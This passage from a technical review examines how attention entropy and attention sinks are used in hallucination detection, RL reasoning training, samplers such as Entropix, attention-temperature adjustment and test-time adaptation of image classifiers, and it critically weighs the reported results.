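The highest sink score in a head almost always belonged to a token in the prompt, typically the start token. Lower-ranked scores more often belonged to tokens in the answer, and Binkowski and colleagues conclude that these later sinks are important for detecting hallucinations. But a high score near the end of a text may not indicate a sink. The last token's score is its attention to itself, and the score of the token before it averages only two weights. A token that gives itself a tenth of its attention can rank highly there even if no other token attends to it. Leaving out the last few tokens would show how much of the signal comes from averaging so few weights.

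Binkowski and colleagues also examined value vectors, since a sink whose value vector is very short has little effect on a head's output. In two sets of results from Llama-3.2-3B, the middle layers that mattered most to the classifier also showed the largest differences in attention output size between hallucinated and correct answers. They think this suggests that the useful sinks are those that strongly affect the output. The evidence is correlational, and some layers didn't fit the pattern.

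SinkProbe reached an AUROC of 0.89 on HaluEval questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered itself. In Aiersilan's tests with ready-made answers, the entropy of a single layer in the same model reached 0.94 without any training. If the two tasks were equally hard, one untrained score would be unlikely to beat a trained classifier that uses thousands of sink scores. The ready-made answers are probably easier to tell apart because the texts themselves differ, although the prompts may also have differed.

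### What symmetric measures miss

Many detectors summarize attention maps with singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Dahlem and colleagues prove that such measures can't distinguish which way information flows, because a matrix always has the same singular values as its transpose, which swaps the roles of the tokens that give and receive attention.

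They also prove that the difference in a measure's value between the two directions has an upper limit. If changing the matrix by some amount never changes the measure by more than L times that amount, then

|F(M) − F(Mᵀ)| ≤ 2L ‖M_asym‖,

where M is a rescaled attention map, Mᵀ is its transpose, and M_asym = (M − Mᵀ)/2 is the part that changes sign when the direction is reversed. If the map is almost symmetric, even a measure designed to detect direction has little to detect.

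This limit matters less for ordinary language models than for models such as BERT, where tokens attend in both directions. In ordinary language models, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the direction is already known and the reverse of a normal attention map can't occur. A bigger problem in practice is that singular values stay the same when the tokens are shuffled. Like entropy, they can't show whether a head attended to the evidence or to punctuation.

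Dahlem and colleagues seem to be mistaken in including LapEigvals among the detectors that can't distinguish the direction of attention. Transposing the matrix in the three-token example and applying the same definition changes the eigenvalues from −0.20, 0.05 and 0 to 0, 0.30 and 0.23. Their theorem covers Laplacians that treat both directions of a link alike, while LapEigvals counts only the attention each token receives.

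### RAUQ and uncertainty-aware heads

Lookback Lens, LapEigvals and SinkProbe all train a classifier on labelled examples. RAUQ doesn't, because it relies on a pattern in certain attention heads, called uncertainty-aware heads. In these heads, each token normally gives a lot of attention to the one just before it, and this attention tends to fall when the model makes a mistake.

RAUQ first selects the head in each layer that attends most to the previous token. It then computes a confidence score for each token in the answer. Each score combines the model's probability for the current token with the previous token's score multiplied by the head's attention to that previous token. A sudden drop in attention therefore lowers the score even if the model assigns the current token a high probability. Because RAUQ also uses output probabilities, its results don't measure the value of attention alone.

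*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) tested RAUQ on a task where output probabilities become uninformative. A model had to copy either a string of zeros, which is easy, or a string of zeros with a single 1, which is harder. As the strings got longer, perplexity and average predictive entropy became almost the same for both, but RAUQ still differed between them.

Measuring attention to the previous token identifies heads that move information forward by one position, but misses heads that copy from elsewhere. Attention entropy doesn't show where attention goes, as already seen in benign and malignant collapse. It is zero both when every token attends only to itself and when every token attends only to the first token.

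Viganò and colleagues propose a measure that separates these cases. It gives each token a weight equal to the average attention it receives, μ, and then splits the head's output into two parts:

AV = 1m + A(V − 1m),

where V contains the value vectors, m is their average using the weights μ, and 1 is a column of ones that gives every token a copy of m. The first part is the same for every token. The second contains whatever the head passes on that differs between tokens.

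To estimate how many distinct patterns a head can pass on, they calculate

(Σₖ λₖ)² / (n Σₖ λₖ²),

where n is the number of tokens and each λₖ shows how strongly one pattern of differences survives the attention step, with one further λ for the part that all tokens share. If every token attends only to itself, all n values are 1 and the result is 1. If every token attends only to the first, just one value is nonzero and the result is 1/n.

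In Llama-3.1-8B, this measure depended less on the strength of the sink than attention entropy or ordinary singular values did. Viganò and colleagues also turned it into a detector that needs no labels. Its largest gains over closely related attention-based methods were in long summarization tasks, where the model has to draw on text throughout the prompt.

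## Attention entropy in reasoning training and test-time adjustment

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. A solution may run to thousands of tokens, and a single reward doesn't show which of them helped. Some researchers use attention entropy to decide which tokens a model should learn from. Others change how widely a trained model spreads its attention, without retraining it.

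### One reward for thousands of tokens

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li et al.) used eight solutions per problem in its experiments and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing one.

The method then calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the mean reward for all solutions to the same problem from that solution's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the correct solutions have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

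Training makes the tokens of good solutions more likely and those of bad solutions less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a correct solution's filler and lucky mistakes as much as its decisive step.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Li and colleagues ranked the tokens of each solution by normalized attention entropy in layer 20 of Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained the model on only the lowest fifth ("anchors") or the highest fifth ("explorers"). The model still wrote whole solutions, but only the selected tokens affected the update. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard competition for US high-school students, and the average over AIME and three other mathematics benchmarks.

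| Tokens used for training | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83% | 34.39% |
| Random fifth | 8.12% | 33.70% |
| Lowest attention entropy | 5.60% | 31.72% |
| Highest attention entropy, all 8 runs | 4.62% | 22.10% |
| Highest attention entropy, the 3 runs that didn't collapse | 12.31% | 35.80% |
| Highest predictive entropy | 1.84% | 34.35% |

Training on a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them, so the updates from different tokens are largely redundant. Training on the lowest-entropy fifth was stable but leveled off earlier. Training on the highest-entropy fifth collapsed in five of eight runs, typically after about 22 steps. In the collapsed runs, solutions shrank to almost nothing, varied wildly in length, or gradually became incoherent. Judging from the averages, these runs solved no AIME problems.

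The three surviving runs did unusually well on AIME, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that high-entropy tokens contain useful information about hard problems. This evidence is weak because the researchers picked these runs after seeing which ones survived, and because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain over ordinary training is about two problems. On the other three benchmarks, the surviving runs scored about the same as ordinary training, going by the table's figures (43.6% and 43.9%), although the paper's text reports 46.1% for the surviving runs.

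To see why the groups behave differently, the researchers compared the update from each group of tokens with the update from all tokens. The update from a random fifth of the tokens stayed closest in direction to the full update throughout training. The update from the low-entropy tokens was well aligned at first, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7, but became less so later. The high-entropy tokens often produced large updates, but in the middle of training these were only weakly aligned with the full update.

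Update size alone doesn't explain the collapses, because training on low-entropy tokens worked with both larger and smaller updates. Averaging the loss over the selected fifth of tokens makes updates about five times as large as dividing by the total number of tokens. Training on high-entropy tokens was unstable with the larger updates, and with the smaller ones the model learned little and its solutions often became short.

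### Position, loss and confidence

Attention entropy might only reflect something simpler, such as a token's position. To test this, Li and colleagues trained on only the first fifth or only the last fifth of each solution. The first fifth taught the model almost nothing, and the last fifth worked better but fell far short of ordinary training. Neither reproduced the pattern in the table, so the entropy groups aren't just the beginning or end of a solution. Position could still matter in a subtler way. A better test would use a random group of tokens with the same spread of positions as the high-entropy tokens. The paper describes such a group but gives no results for it.

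They also sorted tokens by the size of their contribution to the loss. Tokens with the largest contributions gave steady improvement, and those with the smallest gave almost none, which again doesn't match.

Selecting tokens by predictive entropy produced nearly the reverse of the attention result. Training on the tokens where the model was least sure what to write next matched ordinary training on average, though not on AIME. Training on the tokens where it was most sure failed, and the solutions shrank to nearly zero length.

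### How the two entropies are related

Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and predictive entropy was −0.19, so a linear fit on one explains only about 4% of the variation in the other. Words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to have high predictive entropy but concentrated attention, while "divide" and "minus" were easy to predict but had attention spread over many tokens.

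*Thermometer of Thoughts* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of the opposite sign. In four models, tokens with high predictive entropy also tended to have high attention entropy, especially on competition problems. The link was weak on the easier GSM8K problems.

The two studies calculate different things. Yu and colleagues use only the largest attention weights at each step, and they group tokens by predictive entropy before correlating the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual tokens, so it can turn a weak relationship into a strong correlation, but it wouldn't normally reverse the sign. The sign probably depends on the model, the layer or the way entropy is calculated.

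*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) measured predictive entropy and attention entropy in four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as they answered TruthfulQA questions. A DeepSeek model had much lower predictive entropy than a Llama model (0.12 versus 0.57) but slightly higher attention entropy (1.90 versus 1.81). This comparison of whole models adds little because the values are unnormalized and the models' average answer lengths ranged from 26 to 431 tokens.

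### Reweighting from low to high entropy

Since training on one end of the scale either loses information or collapses, Li and colleagues also tried keeping all the tokens and changing how much each one counts. Their schedule starts by favoring low-entropy tokens and moves toward high-entropy ones:

1. Take the normalized attention entropy H at the step that produced each token, and apply a softmax to H / 0.8 over all the tokens in the batch.
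2. Rescale the results to a number u, which is 0 for the lowest-entropy token and 1 for the highest.
3. Give each token the weight (1 − u)·w_low + u·w_high, and multiply its advantage by this weight.
4. Over the first 80 training steps, lower w_low from 1 to 0 and raise w_high from 0 to 1.

At step 40, every token has a weight of 0.5. From step 80 on, the highest-entropy token has a weight of 1 and the lowest-entropy token has a weight of 0.

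| Tokens favored | AIME | Other three benchmarks | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83% | 43.91% | 34.39% |
| Low entropy throughout | 5.78% | 43.74% | 34.25% |
| High entropy throughout | 5.59% | 45.82% | 35.76% |
| Low entropy, then high | 9.75% | 46.28% | 37.15% |
| High entropy, then low | 3.78% | 47.87% | 36.85% |

These results use entropy from layer 20. The low-to-high schedule scored slightly higher with entropy from layer 8 (37.40%) or layer 31 (37.35%). The improvement over ordinary training looks real, because in three runs of each method, the worst reweighted run (36.28%) beat the best ordinary run (34.85%). Two other Qwen models also improved by about 3.6 points.

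Whether the order matters is less clear. Reversing the schedule lowered scores by only 0.3 points on average, less than the usual difference between runs. The low-to-high order was better on AIME by about two problems out of 30 and worse on the other three benchmarks.

Both schedules that changed over time beat both fixed ones, so some of the gain may come simply from varying the weights. Running the same schedule with the entropy values shuffled among the tokens would help check this, because it would keep the weights but break their connection to attention. The scoring also required an exact match with the reference answer, so part of any gain could come from better formatting.

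Throughout, attention entropy is a signal rather than a control. It sets the training weights, but no term in the loss rewards the model for raising or lowering it. The experiments therefore suggest that entropy can help choose what a model learns from, but they don't show that a model with higher or lower attention entropy reasons better.

*AEGPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators, using whole samples rather than tokens. It measures how much each sample's attention entropy differs between the original model and the one being trained. Samples with a larger difference also tended to show larger gains in reward. This is a correlation, and other measures of how much the model has changed might show it too.

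### Entropix

The best-known early attempt to use attention entropy in reasoning was Entropix, an open-source project from October 2024. Its developer, xjdr, hoped to imitate the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model (*entropix*). *What is entropix doing?* (Kellogg, 2024) explains that the project needed no retraining. It replaced only the sampler, the code that picks the next token from the model's probabilities.

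Entropix relied mainly on predictive entropy and "varentropy", which measures how much the surprise of the possible next tokens varies around its average. Together, these chose between several ways of continuing. Attention entropy then adjusted the settings, as the code excerpts in *Entropix* (2024) show:

- In one branch, the sampler multiplied its temperature by 1.3 + 0.2 × attention entropy, with the result capped at 1.5. This temperature applies to the next-token probabilities, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common.
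- When predictive entropy and varentropy were both above 5, the sampler raised the temperature to at least 2 and reduced top-p by 0.2 × attention entropy, to no less than 0.5. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold that share of the probability. With a top-p of 0.9 and an attention entropy of 1, the new limit would be 0.7.

So diffuse attention made the sampler more adventurous in one case and more selective in the other. Neither rule changed the model's attention.

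The project attracted a lot of excitement, but there was little evidence that it worked. xjdr wrote that the first results "look incredible" but didn't report them, and a follow-up post, Kellogg's *Why is entropix important?* (2024), mentioned gains over "some unspecified baseline". Durner's *Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"* quotes Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, as saying that the project "definitely needs more testing".

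No controlled test of Entropix seems to have been published. A test of whether attention entropy helped would have to compare the full sampler with one that uses only the model's output, and give both the same amount of computation.

### Changing attention temperature during reasoning

Yu and colleagues change attention directly by setting the attention temperature of every layer, usually to between 0.9 and 1.1, while the model writes its solution. This is a small change. In the four-token example from the start of this report, it shifts the entropy from its normal 0.94 nats to somewhere between 0.85 and 1.01.

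Another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the quality of the output. The quality hardly changed between 0.9 and 1.1, and changed only a little between 0.8 and 1.3. Below 0.5 or above 1.7, the reasoning was often unrelated to the question.

The best temperature depended on the problem's difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a lower temperature shortened solutions to easy problems, which helped the model avoid overthinking them. A higher temperature gave longer solutions to hard problems and made a correct answer more likely. Users don't usually know the difficulty in advance, so the method samples solutions at several temperatures, estimates the difficulty, and combines the answers in a weighted vote.

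The main results use Pass@10, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts. The table shows the average Pass@10 over seven benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and programming.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Varying the decoding temperature | Varying the attention temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 58.6% | 62.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.4% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
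| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.8% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B | 53.2% | 56.5% | 57.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 6.78% to 14.20% is relative to ordinary sampling. The middle column is a fairer comparison because it shows the results of changing the decoding temperature, which acts on the next-token probabilities and is an older, simpler way to get varied answers. Varying the attention temperature gained 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points over that method and did better in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, so its advantage is small but fairly consistent.

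Pass@10 can also rise simply because the answers are more varied. On GPQA, a science test that normally has four options per question, the models were right 22% to 27% of the time on a single attempt, about the same as guessing. Their Pass@10 was still as high as 83%, since ten varied guesses will often include the right option. The gain matters in practice only if the vote selects the correct answer. Yu and colleagues report that their voting method improved accuracy by 9.74%.

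It also isn't clear that entropy is responsible. Running a model at several attention temperatures is a bit like sampling from several slightly different models, and almost any small disturbance might make the answers more varied. Adding a little random noise to the attention scores, without changing the average entropy, would help test this. All four models in the table have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

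### Sharpening attention on damaged images

*LookSharp* (Mali and Shelhamer, 2025) explicitly minimizes attention entropy to adapt an image classifier to damaged images as it sees them, without labels. The method uses DINOv3-Base, a vision transformer with a special token that collects information from the image patches for the classifier.

For each batch of 128 images, the method measures how widely this token spreads its attention over the patches in the last layer. It computes the entropy for each attention head and averages the results. It then takes one gradient step on all the model's parameters to lower this average. The model classifies the batch and returns to its original state before the next one.

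The entropy covers only the attention weights on the image patches, rescaled to sum to one. It leaves out the special token itself and the model's register tokens, which contain no part of the picture. Averaging the heads' weights before computing the entropy worked less well, probably because different heads attend to different things.

Mali and Shelhamer tested the method on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. They compared it with an established method that lowers the entropy of the classifier's output instead, and with a combination of the two.

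| Type of damage | Unadapted | Lower output entropy | Lower attention entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 47.54% | 53.47% | 52.89% | 54.02% |
| Elastic distortion | 33.94% | 42.35% | 47.64% | 44.15% |
| Glass blur | 21.68% | 37.95% | 38.20% | 38.69% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.15% | 40.78% | 32.87% | 40.95% |

Lowering attention entropy helped most with blur and distortion, which make the model's attention more diffuse. It slightly reduced accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. On undamaged images, it reduced accuracy from 83.57% to 82.95%, while the combination raised it to 83.80%.

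Adding the attention goal to the output goal gained only about half a point on average. The learning rate was also chosen using the same damaged images used for testing, which probably makes all the adapted results look somewhat better than they would on new data. A 2026 workshop version of *LookSharp* also reports improvements on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

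The experiment shows that training a model to lower its attention entropy can improve its predictions. But the gradient step changes every parameter, including those that determine which features the model extracts from each patch. Lowering the attention temperature in the last layer would reduce the same entropy without changing those features. If that improved predictions as much, it would be much stronger evidence that sharper attention itself helps.

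### The best temperature when the data change

Sometimes attention should be less sharp. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) examines which temperature is best for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt when those examples differ from the training data.

They work with a simplified transformer that has one attention layer and an approximation to softmax. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and labels, where the label is a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input, plus random noise. The weights are different in every prompt, and the model has to predict the label of a new input. For very long prompts and large d, the expected squared error has the form

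P/τ² − Q/τ + R,

where P, Q and R don't depend on the temperature τ. This is a quadratic in 1/τ, so if P and Q are positive, the error is smallest at τ = 2P/Q. As τ grows, the error approaches R, which is the error from always predicting zero. A higher temperature in this model therefore mainly shrinks the predictions.

Suppose that during training the inputs and the task weights both had a variance of 1. If the inputs now have variance a, the task weights have variance b, the noise has variance σ² and the prompt has length l, the best temperature is approximately

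τ = a + (σ²/b + ad) / l.

The temperature should be higher when inputs vary more, because they produce more extreme attention scores than those in training. It should also be higher when labels are noisier, since the model should rely on them less, but label noise matters less as the number of examples grows.

With d = 50, 5,000 examples and almost no noise, the formula gives a best temperature of 1.01 for unchanged data and 2.02 if the input variance doubles. With 50 examples, it gives 2 and 4. The best temperature can therefore be well above 1 even when the data haven't changed, so raising it can improve results without correcting for distribution shift.

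In simulations of the simplified model, the calculated temperature brought predictions close to the best possible ones after a change in the inputs. The formula doesn't apply directly to a language model, so for Llama2-7B, Demir and Doğan used a rule of thumb based on it, setting the temperature according to the variance of the attention scores divided by their mean.

This model answered science questions from the SCIQ dataset. The prompt included example answers, some of which were replaced with wrong but related ones. The adjusted temperature improved exact-match accuracy over a range of prompt lengths and error rates, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong examples. A likely reason is that spreading attention over more examples makes the model less dependent on any single bad one. If most of the examples are wrong in the same way, though, attending to more of them may not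 help.
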